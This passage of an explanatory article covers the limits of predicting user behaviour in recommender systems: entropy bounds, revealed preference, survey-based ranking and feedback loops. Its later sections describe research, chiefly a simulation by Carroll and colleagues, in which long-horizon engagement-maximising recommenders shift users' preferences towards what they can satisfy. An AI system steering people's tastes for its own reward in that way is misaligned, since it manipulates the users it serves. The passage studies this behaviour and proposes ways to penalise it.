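Sguerra and colleagues also used their estimates in a matrix factorisation model, replacing simple play counts with weights that favour interactions at the play counts and intervals where people usually listen. On the Deezer data, the share of held-out songs that the model placed in its top ten rose from 2.39% to 2.47%. The improvement was small, but most users in the data had played most of their songs only once, which left the method no repeat plays to use for those songs.

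### From ratings to choices

The magic barrier for RMSE requires an average to predict, but choices of what to watch next, such as a documentary or a baking clip, can't be averaged. Researchers instead find the limits on predicting choices using entropy, which measures how uncertain the next choice is.

Suppose that, given everything in Ruth's history, the chance that she will next play a documentary is 1/2, a baking clip 1/4, a stand-up special 1/8 and the Bulgarian choir 1/8. The best possible predictor always names the documentary and is right half the time. The entropy, in bits, is the sum over all the options of:

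probability × log₂(1 / probability)

The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. If the four options were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits and the best predictor would be right a quarter of the time.

Researchers don't know these probabilities, but they can estimate the entropy from how much a person's record repeats itself. In 2010 Chaoming Song and colleagues did this for the movements of 45,000 mobile phone users, recorded as a sequence of phone masts. They converted the entropy into a limit on accuracy and concluded that an ideal algorithm could predict a person's next location at most 93% of the time, on average. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reviews the many studies that have since applied the method to other behaviour, including shopping and listening.

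The conversion uses Fano's inequality. If S is the entropy and N is the number of possible next items, the upper limit Π on accuracy is the solution of:

S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

The right-hand side is the highest entropy possible when the favourite has probability Π, which occurs when all the other items share the remaining probability equally. So if the best predictor could be right more often than Π, the entropy would have to be lower than S. For Ruth, with an entropy of 1.75 bits and four options, the solution is about 53%, slightly above the 50% that the best predictor achieves.

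With a large catalogue the limit becomes much looser. This table gives the solutions for an entropy of 5 bits:

| Possible next items | Upper limit on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 32 | 3% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 1,000,000 | 79% |

With 32 items, an entropy of 5 bits means that all of them are equally likely, so no method can predict the choice correctly more than 1 time in 32 on average. The same entropy could come from a person with a million items to choose from who plays one favourite 79% of the time and otherwise picks at random from the whole catalogue. The upper limit on accuracy given by Fano's inequality has to cover this case, however unusual such behaviour may be.

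It is also unclear what N should be for a recommender. It could be the whole catalogue, the 500 candidates that reach the full model, or the items related to the user's interests. *Predictability of Complex Systems* describes one proposal, which is to lengthen the list of recommendations until accuracy stops rising and use that length as N.

Attempts to tighten the limit can set it too low. In *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) estimated limits for four shopping datasets. They narrowed the range using the typical popularity of the top items, then applied a correction from simulated data. On two of the datasets, their estimated limits for a single guess were 18.5% and 18.1%, but existing algorithms were already right 22.5% of the time. After such corrections, the figure is an estimate of the task's difficulty and no longer a proven limit.

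### A lower bound on the best accuracy

A newer method avoids the choice of N by asking how accurate the best predictor must at least be. Xu, Ding and Li (2026), in *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems*, prove that:

best attainable accuracy ≥ 1 / 2^entropy

The entropy is the average of log₂(1 / probability) over the options, weighted by their probabilities. The favourite is the most probable option, so its term is the smallest, and the average is at least as large. The favourite's probability is therefore at least 1 / 2^entropy, and a predictor that always names the favourite is right at least that often.

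An entropy of 5 bits corresponds to 2⁵ = 32 equally likely options, whatever the size of the catalogue. The best possible predictor must therefore be right at least 1 time in 32, or about 3% of the time. It can do much better than this lower bound. In Ruth's example, the bound is 1 / 2^1.75, or about 30%, but the best predictor is right 50% of the time. Existing models may do worse than 3%, because the bound applies only to the best possible predictor. For 5 bits and a catalogue of a million items, the two bounds together show only that the limit on accuracy is between 3% and 79%.

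In practice, the researchers use sample entropy, which measures how often two stretches of a sequence that have matched so far also match at the next step. The proof's guarantee applies only to the true entropy of the next choice, so the value of these estimates depends on how well they work in tests.

On artificial sequences with a known limit, the new estimates were typically off by 0.03 to 0.08, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 for estimates from Fano's inequality. When the researchers enlarged the catalogue but kept the true limit the same, the new estimate barely changed, while the Fano estimate rose.

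They then trained 18 sequential models on each of 11 real datasets and recorded how often the best model placed the next item in its top 20. The results ranged from 2% for bookmarked web pages to 73% for exercises in an algebra course, where the high score may reflect the order of the lessons more than the students' tastes. Ranking the datasets by estimated predictability gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the best model's score, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for estimates based on Fano's inequality.

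The method therefore seems good at identifying which datasets are hard. It is less useful for judging how much predictions could still improve, because the theory concerns a single guess and the test allowed twenty. With a single guess, the best model was never right on three of the datasets.

### Who is harder to predict

Xu and colleagues also split each dataset's users into two groups in several ways. Predictability tended to be lower for people who had a stronger taste for novelty, picked many rarely chosen items, or had short histories. The best models' scores showed a similar gap between the two novelty groups.

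The researchers interpret the difference as a sign that novelty seekers explore more. But they measured novelty by how unpopular an item was with everyone, not by whether it was new to the person. By that measure, someone who plays the same three obscure jazz albums every night seeks more novelty than someone who tries a different hit each day. The result for short histories is also hard to interpret, because a person's habits are harder to detect with less data.

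Predictable users also made better training data. The researchers trained a model on a fixed set of histories plus histories from additional people, and tested it on the same task each time. It did best when the additional people were highly predictable and worst when they were the least predictable. This gives an engineer with a limited budget a reason to leave out people with irregular habits, although the researchers did not test how well the resulting model served those people.

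### What would raise the limits

All of these limits depend on the information the predictor has. A service with data on Ruth's headache could predict 4 stars on the nine ordinary evenings and 2 on the tenth. Its error would fall from 0.6 to zero, even though her ratings would vary as much as before.

Studies of people's movements suggest that context can raise the limit on prediction. In check-in data from New York and Tokyo, the estimated limit on how accurately people's next location could be predicted rose markedly when researchers accounted for the time of day, the type of place and the activity. But more data does not always help. Another team combined check-ins from Instagram and Foursquare and found no significant gain, apparently because people used Instagram for special outings and Foursquare for their routines.

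The limits also depend on how specific the prediction must be. When researchers divided a map into smaller squares, the estimated limit for one person's movements fell from about 93% to 90%, because the same journeys now passed through more distinct places. Likewise, predicting that Ruth will watch a documentary is easier than predicting which one. A claim that people are "93% predictable" means little without the size of the squares and the time between observations.

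Suppose Ruth plays the Bulgarian choir one evening, though nothing in her record suggested she would. She may have tapped the wrong title, which is noise. A friend may have mentioned the choir at lunch, and a service that knew about the conversation might have predicted the choice. Or she may be exploring, and picked it because she did not know whether she would like it. The entropy of her record rises in the same way in all three cases.

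Exploration is common enough to limit prediction. *Predictability of Complex Systems* reviews a study of movement in which 20% to 25% of trips were to places the person had not been before, and the people who explored most were the hardest to predict. Exploration can also change a person's later choices, which a slip of the finger usually does not. If Ruth is moved by the choir, she may look for more of the same, and if she is bored, she may never play it again. Other listeners' records may allow a good guess about how she will react, but her own record contains no reaction to the music until she has listened.

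## Why behaviour is an imperfect guide to what people want

Even the best possible preference model would only predict what Ruth does. To infer what she wants, designers assume that people's choices show what they prefer, an assumption economists call revealed preference. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) observes that the usual accuracy tests treat behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction. A model therefore gets full credit for predicting that Ruth will watch a baking clip, even if she regrets watching it.

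### The case for trusting choices

Revealed preference has a lot in its favour. If Ruth spends an hour on a documentary, she gives up whatever else she could have done with that hour, but she gives up nothing by saying in a survey that she loves documentaries. Someone who wants to seem cultured can easily claim to love opera in a questionnaire, but would have to sit through a lot of it to give the same impression in a viewing record. Choices are also plentiful, and a service may record dozens in an evening from a person who never answers a survey.

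Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their stated preferences. What people say they want may not predict what they do, and they may give the answer they think the questioner wants.

Platforms' own experiments also support the assumption that behaviour reflects what people want. Several have compared feeds ranked by predicted engagement with chronological feeds. *Ranking by Engagement* reports that people with the engagement-ranked feeds consistently spent more time on the platform and were substantially more likely to still be using it in the long run. If these feeds only kept people scrolling for longer than they wanted, one might expect them to stop coming back.

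### Two selves and one viewing record

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl may want more, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. A host who looks only at the nearly empty bowl will refill it in both cases.

Their model divides a person into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to each item as it comes, and if the item appeals to it, the person goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and allows for what the impulsive self will do there. The model has four quantities:

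- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants to continue.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps the person there for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These are worth nothing to the reflective self, and each one costs W in lost time. So:

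expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second formula gives a negative number, the person does not open the app at all.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9 for Ruth. She then wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens if the service makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Welfare |
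|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.8, Ruth's sessions get 40% longer and her welfare falls by 80%. An engineer who sees only session length would think the changes were working until Ruth suddenly quit.

Sessions can also get longer because the content has improved. If p stays at 0 and q rises to about 0.929, Ruth again watches 14 items on average, but her welfare is 7 instead of 1. An observer who sees only session length cannot tell the two cases apart.

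The same change often makes content both more moreish and more valuable. Suppose v equals 1.5 + p. As p increases, Ruth's welfare rises from 5 to a peak of about 9.7, when she watches 12 items per session, then falls to zero at about 24 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her welfare only up to 12 items per session. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that even a company that cared only about its users' welfare would have this problem if it judged their welfare by session length.

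Retention is better evidence than session length, because only the reflective self decides whether to come back. But in the model, Ruth comes back as reliably when visits give her a welfare of 1 as when they give her a welfare of 5. Her return shows only that she expects, perhaps wrongly, that a visit will be better than the alternative.

The model also assumes that the reflective self is right about what is good for the person. Someone who plans to read history every evening and watches comedy instead may have misjudged what she enjoys.

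### How far ahead a user must look

If a service learns from what Ruth watches and plays, she can try to train it by refusing the things that tempt her. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates when this is worth the effort. As in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a reflective self decides whether to engage, but in Shirali's model an impulsive self decides for how long.

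One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose each recommendation of calm music is worth 10 to this person and each of the singer's songs is worth 8. The singer's songs keep the person listening for longer, so a service that maximises listening time would recommend them over the calm music.

If Ruth accepts the singer every time, she gets 8 per recommendation. If she refuses the first song, she gets nothing for that round, but the service learns what kind of listener she is and plays calm music from then on. Over n recommendations, accepting gives her 8n and refusing gives her 10(n − 1). The two are equal when n is 5, so refusing pays only if she looks more than five recommendations ahead. In general:

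critical horizon = value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

If the singer were worth 9 to her, the horizon would be 10. A listener with a shorter horizon keeps accepting the songs, so the service never gets evidence that she would have preferred something else.

A button for showing disinterest can shorten the critical horizon, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose the singer holds Ruth's attention twice as long as calm music does, and pressing the button lowers her payoff by 0.5. Her best strategy is to press it and still play the song just under half the time. On average she gives up about 4.5 in the first round instead of 8, and the critical horizon falls from 5 to 3.25. Pressing the button is informative because listeners who want the singer have no reason to make the effort.

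Ruth's horizon also depends on other people. If enough listeners share her taste and act on it, the service will offer calm music from the start, so she will not need to refuse anything.

These results come from a simplified model rather than measurements of real users. Shirali assumes that people know what each item is worth to them and that the service has an exact model of how each type of user behaves. A real service might need many refusals to reach the right conclusion, so the burden on users could be much heavier.

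### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested how far engagement and stated preferences diverge on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each of them. The researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

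The table gives the effect of engagement ranking relative to the chronological feed, in standard deviations of the answers for the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
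| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |

Over all tweets, participants liked the engagement-based selection slightly more than the chronological one, which mildly supports the assumption that behaviour reveals what people want. The results for political tweets support it less, because participants were less likely to say they wanted the ones the algorithm chose. The chronological feed is a demanding comparison because participants had chosen its accounts themselves, although earlier recommendations may have influenced some of those choices.

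Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had most wanted to see, out of about twenty. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-based feed. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It was less hostile mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, hostility fell considerably and the feed did not tilt further towards the reader's own side.

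Nobody used this third feed. The researchers ranked it by people's real answers, but a platform would have to predict most of them. The researchers could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, roughly half of which Twitter's algorithm had selected. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall.

Some kinds of engagement seem to be better evidence of what people want than others. Epstein and colleagues surveyed X users and compared their personal values with their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the correlation was −0.15 for posts that the algorithm promoted. This mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

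People's likes and reposts also correlated fairly well with their values (0.22 to 0.41). Their replies hardly did (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats), perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's published weights for them are high, so a user who argues with posts she dislikes may be shown more such posts. Epstein and colleagues have not tested causally whether arguing explains the weak correlations for replies, and their data on individual behaviour cover only 961 actions by 149 people.

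An experiment can avoid some of the uncertainty about what people want by measuring their preferences before showing them any recommendations. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) did this, then offered people choices through several personalised algorithms. People chose options of higher expected value when the algorithm served only their own measured preferences. A video service can rarely work this way, because viewers cannot report in advance how much they like a choir they have never heard.

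### From choice to preference to welfare

Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that the problem is more fundamental than bad data. In the usual account, a recommender estimates a user's preferences and then recommends items that are good for her. They point out that this is a claim about welfare, which justifies recommenders by how well they satisfy preferences.

The justification works only if choices are evidence of preferences and satisfying those preferences makes people better off. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare relate, and therefore no explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare. They say researchers instead refer vaguely to old economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since contradicted.

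Ruth's viewing record is good evidence of her preferences only if "preferences" means what she chooses. The word can also mean what she would endorse on reflection, and satisfying those preferences is more plausibly good for her. A designer who uses the first meaning when collecting data and the second when defending the product has not shown that the product benefits anyone.

Grüne-Yanoff (2022) explains that some economists, working in behavioural welfare economics, have tried to repair the link between preference and welfare by counting only attitudes that do not result from errors in deliberation. He argues that understanding preferences as dispositions is not enough for this purpose. To apply the idea, a video service would have to separate the clips Ruth watched because they started automatically from those she would endorse.

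Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech Platforms*, doubt that preferences are the right standard, because people may choose based on false beliefs and platforms help form the preferences they then satisfy. The two economists favour Amartya Sen's capability approach, which focuses on what people are really able to do and be. Applied to Ruth, this means considering whether she has worthwhile alternatives to scrolling and is free to take them. That question is useful for a regulator but hard to turn into a score for ranking videos.

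Khosrowi and Beck outline a multidisciplinary research programme to supply the missing account of welfare. Their argument is about whether the field has justified its claim to benefit users, so recommendations could still be good for people even if nobody had properly explained why.

### A designer's reply

A designer could accept most of this and still keep using behavioural data. The service has to put something at the top of Ruth's screen, and any order, even a random or chronological one, favours some items over others. Librarians recommended books for centuries without a settled theory of welfare. A designer needs a signal that does better than the available alternatives, and most people would surely choose a modern recommender over a random selection from the catalogue.

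The designer could add that companies optimise for more than clicks. According to *Ranking by Engagement*, executives care most about long-run retention and would generally give up substantial engagement for more daily users. In Lawfare, a group of writers that includes Instagram policy staff points out that recommenders also use survey responses, and that Instagram excludes some sensationalist and misleading content from its recommendations. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that many platforms already use predicted survey answers in ranking, and that this can improve retention.

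Relying too heavily on people's reflective judgements is also risky. When asked to judge how they spent an evening, people may disown whatever they did just for fun, and a feed built on those judgements could be so high-minded that people wouldn't want to use it. It is also paternalistic for a company to override people's choices for their own good.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks designers must settle the theory of welfare first. It defends retention less well, because people may return to a service only because their friends are there or they have no better option. But it makes the dispute a practical one about what evidence to add to behaviour, and the most common proposal is to ask people.

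### Ranking by survey answers

Few people answer surveys, so a platform cannot rank everyone's feed directly by their answers. It can collect answers from a sample of users, train a model to predict how any user would answer about any item, and include that prediction in the ranking.

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that Meta ran on a feed of recommended videos. In December 2024 and January 2025, Meta asked users in 18 countries how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", and received 63,708 answers. The question could appear after any video, including one the person had skipped. For comparison, Meta asked other users whether the video was worth their time or how well it matched their interests.

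The researchers then tried to predict who would come back the next day. A model with a month of behavioural history, among other data, was right 78% of the time. When they added the answer about returning, accuracy rose to 83%. The answers to the other two questions made no significant difference.

For use in the live feed, they trained a simple model to estimate the probability of a positive answer. If the estimate for a video is above 0.76, the system raises the video's score by a fixed amount. If it is below 0.38, the system lowers the score, and the reduction grows with the distance below 0.38. Scores in between do not change. In a 14-day A/B test, the new ranking had these effects:

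| Measure | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% (±0.026) |
| Like rate | +0.169% (±0.100) |
| Skip rate | −0.188% (±0.085) |
| Reported content | −1.36% (±0.11) |
| "Not interested" responses | −2.6% (±1.3) |

Retention barely changed, but complaints fell by noticeably more. People saw less content they disliked, and the platform lost no engagement.

It is less clear that the ranking moved closer to what people want on reflection. The question asks Ruth to forecast her own behaviour, and she could truthfully answer "very likely" about baking clips she wishes she would stop watching. Bakhshi and colleagues judged the three questions by how well they predicted a return to the platform. "Worth your time" failed this test, but that does not make it a worse measure of value, because people may well return to things that are not worth their time.

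The live model also relies heavily on behaviour. Its inputs include predicted engagement, past interactions and negative feedback, so the survey changes what the system predicts more than it changes the evidence the system uses. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only short-term returns and do not establish longer-run value to users.

### Long-term user value

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which platforms optimise for people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences" by whatever method they choose. It treats the settings and controls people use to state their preferences as the most reliable evidence, although only a fraction of users adopt them. Without these, platforms could use surveys or the accounts people follow. They may make predictions for everyone else if they base them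 on what some users have explicitly said they want. Platforms could also ask small groups to deliberate at length about what the recommender should aim for, and apply the results more widely.

The institute also suggests using independent surveys as a check. If many users say they regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control of their use, the platform is failing to serve their long-term preferences, regardless of its own metrics. Surveys would catch cases that retention figures miss, such as users who return every night but later regret it.

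### What surveys miss

Most ranking surveys cover only one item at a time. Ruth might honestly say that each of her baking clips was worth her time and still wish she had gone to bed after the first. Any harm comes from the whole evening of watching, which a question about a single clip can't measure. These surveys also leave out second-order desires, such as whether she would like to want fewer baking clips.

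People who answer the survey may also differ from those who don't. Bakhshi and colleagues weighted their data by age, region and past activity to correct for this, but weighting cannot correct for traits that the platform does not record. If people who feel uneasy about their viewing tend to dismiss the survey, the model will get little data about their unease.

People who do answer requests for feedback can be as inconsistent as people who rate the same film twice. Sgarro and Ramachandran note that users face these requests constantly and can respond without reflecting critically. They also warn that people adapt to their circumstances, so someone with poor internet access may report being as satisfied as someone with every advantage because she has learned to expect less.

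People can also adapt to a feed. After thirty evenings of baking clips, Ruth may sincerely say she wants more of them, and the service would record her answer as an explicit preference even if its own recommendations had created that preference.

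## How recommendations change the preferences they predict

If Ruth watches baking clips most nights after a month of seeing them at the top of her screen, the recommender has probably changed her viewing habits, but it is harder to establish whether it has changed her preferences. Researchers call a preference change caused by recommendations an induced preference shift. Three other effects can produce the same viewing record.

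### Four effects that look alike

The simplest explanation is limited exposure. Ruth plays baking clips because they are what the screen shows her, and she would go back to documentaries if they appeared in the same place.

Recommendations can also change preferences through familiarity. People tend to like things more after encountering them several times, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Robert Zajonc demonstrated it in 1968 with nonsense words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of faces. The effect may help explain why Deezer listeners became more likely to play a song again over their first ten or so plays. Ruth may have grown fond of one presenter she has seen thirty times, without caring much about baking.

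A predicted rating can act as an anchor for the user's own rating. If the service shows Ruth a predicted rating of 4.5 stars for a film, she may give it 3.5 when she would otherwise have given it 3.

Finally, her taste may have changed in a lasting way, so that she now enjoys baking programmes in general. A different test can help to identify each effect:

| Effect | What changes | Test |
|---|---|---|
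| Limited exposure | The options in front of her | Show both kinds of video equally prominently, and the difference disappears |
| Familiarity | Her liking for things she has seen before | Offer new clips with new presenters, and the difference shrinks |
| Anchoring | Her rating | Hide the prediction before she rates, and the difference disappears |
| Lasting change of taste | Her liking for a kind of thing | The difference survives all of these tests, months later |

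The effects can also lead to one another. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that preferences and behaviour influence each other, and that people tend to prefer activities they find easy. Ruth might watch baking clips only because they are there, try a recipe, get better at baking and come to love it.

The direct evidence on anchoring comes from laboratory experiments. In 2013 Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues published three experiments with television programmes and jokes, in which people's ratings moved towards the predictions they had seen. The size of the effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was. In 2003 Dan Cosley and colleagues had found a similar effect when people rated films again on MovieLens.

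These experiments come closer to measuring preferences than most, because they ask people how much they like something. But people can change their rating without enjoying the item any more or less, and a rating given right after a prediction is not evidence of a lasting change. Anchoring can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If Ruth's unprompted rating would be 3 stars and she gives 3.5 after seeing a prediction of 4.5, the recorded error falls from 1.5 stars to 1.

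### How the feedback loop can mislead

All four effects can enter the feedback loop. Ruth chooses only from the items the system shows her, and the experience may change what she likes. The service then records what she chose, but not what she would have chosen from a different selection, and engineers retrain the model on that record.

The loop can produce an apparent preference even if nobody's taste changes. Suppose Ruth likes documentaries and baking clips equally. Each evening she has a 40% chance of playing the first item on her screen and a 10% chance of playing the second, whatever they are. The service ranks the kind she has played more often first, and baking starts ahead because of the clips that ran while she was on the phone. If baking stays first and documentaries second for thirty evenings, she will play about 12 baking clips and 3 documentaries. She will then appear to prefer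 baking by four to one. The service would have to put documentaries first on some evenings to find out that she likes both equally.

Allison Chaney and colleagues simulated this kind of loop in their 2018 paper *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Algorithmic confounding occurs when engineers train a recommender on behaviour that earlier recommendations have influenced. The simulated users' choices became more alike, and the users got less value from them.

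### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) traced a feedback loop in an experiment on one of China's largest short-video apps. In spring 2022 the platform worked with 28 celebrities on short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, it raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped once a user had been shown a reminder, so it directly changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a typical day's feed.

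The researchers compared 100,000 users who were eligible for the boost with 100,000 who were not. About 18% of the first group and 2% of the second received a reminder. During the campaign, the first group spent 14.75% more time on the app at night and 2.18% more time overall. Eight weeks later, their night-time use was still 3.6% higher, but the difference in total use had disappeared after about six weeks. Time spent on live streams, which were outside the video feed, did not change.

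Luo and colleagues think some people already wanted more celebrity content than the recommender had been showing them. Because it rarely showed them such videos, it had little data to correct the mistake. The reminders supplied some, and the model adjusted. Over the next eight weeks, the share of games videos in the boosted group's feeds was 3.9% higher than in the other group's, and the share of celebrity entertainment was 0.6% higher.

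The experiment is good evidence that a brief change in recommendations can alter feeds and behaviour for weeks. It is weaker evidence about taste, because the researchers measured what people saw and watched, not how much they liked it. In almost every category, people also became more likely to watch the videos the app showed them. Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to better matching and argue that habit alone would not have reshaped the feeds in this way. But a week of later nights could have formed a habit that contributed. It is also a little hard to explain by better matching why games gained so much more than celebrity videos.

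### Why a longer horizon can make a shift pay

Luo and colleagues describe a model that changed to fit people's tastes. If engineers reward a recommender for engagement over a long enough period, it can also earn more reward by shifting people's tastes toward what it can supply.

Suppose that serving Ruth's present taste for documentaries earns the system 0.5 units of engagement at each step. Baking clips earn only 0.3 for the first five steps, while she is getting used to them, but 0.8 at every step after that. Over n steps, documentaries earn 0.5n. If n is at least 5, baking earns:

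5 × 0.3 + (n − 5) × 0.8 = 0.8n − 2.5

The two totals are equal when n is about 8.3, so the shift pays from the ninth step on.

| Steps counted | Serve present taste | Shift the taste |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 13.5 |

A system that counts only the next response, which engineers call myopic, would choose documentaries, while one that counts twenty steps would choose baking. Engineers often use a discount factor slightly below 1 instead of a fixed cutoff, multiplying the value of each later response by the factor once for each step of delay. In this example, the system would choose baking if the fifth power of the factor is above 0.4, which means a factor above about 0.83.

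To maximise long-run engagement, engineers often use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error to increase its total reward. If some tastes yield more engagement and recommendations can move people towards them, training may find a sequence of items that does so, even if nobody intends it.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests that some tastes are easier to satisfy because the service may have more content for them, and because people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. In the paper's simulation, some tastes also made people's choices more predictable.

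The same arithmetic applies if the five poor steps introduce Ruth to opera and she ends up loving it. The arithmetic shows when a shift in preferences benefits the system, but not whether the shift is objectionable.

### Forecasting a shift before release

Carroll and colleagues propose that designers estimate how a new recommender would change people's preferences before releasing it. As in matrix factorisation, they model how much a person values an item as the dot product of the person's vector and the item's vector, but the person's vector can change at every step.

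Nobody can observe these preferences directly, so the researchers assume that the better an item fits a person's current preferences compared with the other items on the screen, the more likely she is to pick it. They train a neural network on past screens and choices. From Ruth's history, the network estimates the probabilities of various preferences she might have at the next step, and the assumed rule converts these probabilities into a prediction of her choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices people made.

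The researchers forecast the effect of a new recommender by running the feedback loop inside this model. The network estimates Ruth's preferences, the new recommender produces a screen of recommendations, and the program draws a simulated choice and adds it to her history. Repeating this many times gives a range of paths her preferences might take.

The designers then need something to compare these paths with. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines that they call "safe". One is the person's initial preferences. The other is the preferences she would develop if the system filled her screens at random, which they call the "natural" shift and treat as a rough approximation to having no recommender. They measure the distance from a baseline by valuing the items she chooses in two ways and adding up the differences over all steps:

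excess = value under the preferences the recommender induces − value under the baseline preferences

Suppose that after a month with the new recommender, Ruth would value a baking clip at 0.9. She would value it at 0.2 under her initial preferences and at 0.3 under the preferences she would have developed with random screens. For a documentary, the three values, in the same order, are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. After the month with the recommender, she would therefore value the clip 0.7 more than she did initially, and the documentary the same.

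To penalise the excess, the researchers train the recommender to maximise a weighted sum of all three values instead of engagement alone. With equal weights, as in their experiments, the baking clip scores 1.4 and the documentary 1.7, so the system would recommend the documentary even though the clip would get more engagement.

### What happened in the simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated people because they needed to know everyone's true preferences. They represented each person's taste as a direction on a circle and started everyone near 130 degrees. People whose tastes were near either of two other points chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The simulated people's tastes tended to shift towards ones they expected the recommender to satisfy well.

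The table shows the average total value of the items people chose. The "long-horizon" systems used reinforcement learning to maximise the total over time.

| Value judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
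| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon system got the most engagement and moved people's preferences far from where they started. Their final choices had no value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalised version stayed much closer to both baselines.

Engagement of 5.28 is 30% below 7.49, but only 8% below that of the ordinary myopic system. Carroll and colleagues describe engagement as slightly lower, though few companies would consider a 30% loss slight.

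These figures rely on access to the simulated people's true preferences, which no real designer has, so the researchers also trained long-horizon systems using only their learned model. Judged by the true preferences, the penalised system scored 15.52 in total and the ordinary one 3.36. The learned model gave the same ranking but scored the ordinary system at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. A designer who relied on it would have chosen the better system but underestimated how bad the other was.

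### Short-horizon systems shift preferences too

Restricting a system to the next response removes its incentive to change people's preferences for later gain, but those preferences can still change. In the simulation, the ordinary myopic system pushed preferences towards the same region as the long-horizon system, though less strongly. In Ruth's case, a myopic system might show baking clips only because they score highest today, and she might grow fonder of them as a result. An earlier version of the work, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), argues for this reason that designers should measure and limit shifts directly instead of relying on short horizons.

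The simulation shows that such shifts are possible but doesn't measure how common they are. Carroll and colleagues designed it to reward manipulation, and they write that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice. On a real service, the method would also depend on the assumed rule for how people choose.

The baselines are also debatable. A random selection from a video catalogue would mostly be things Ruth has no interest in and might put her off the service altogether, so it is a strange standard for what is natural. Comparing her later preferences with her initial ones penalises any change, including changes she would welcome. Carroll and colleagues accept that their approach will penalise some harmless systems, and present the baselines as a cautious starting point.

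### Podcasts on Spotify

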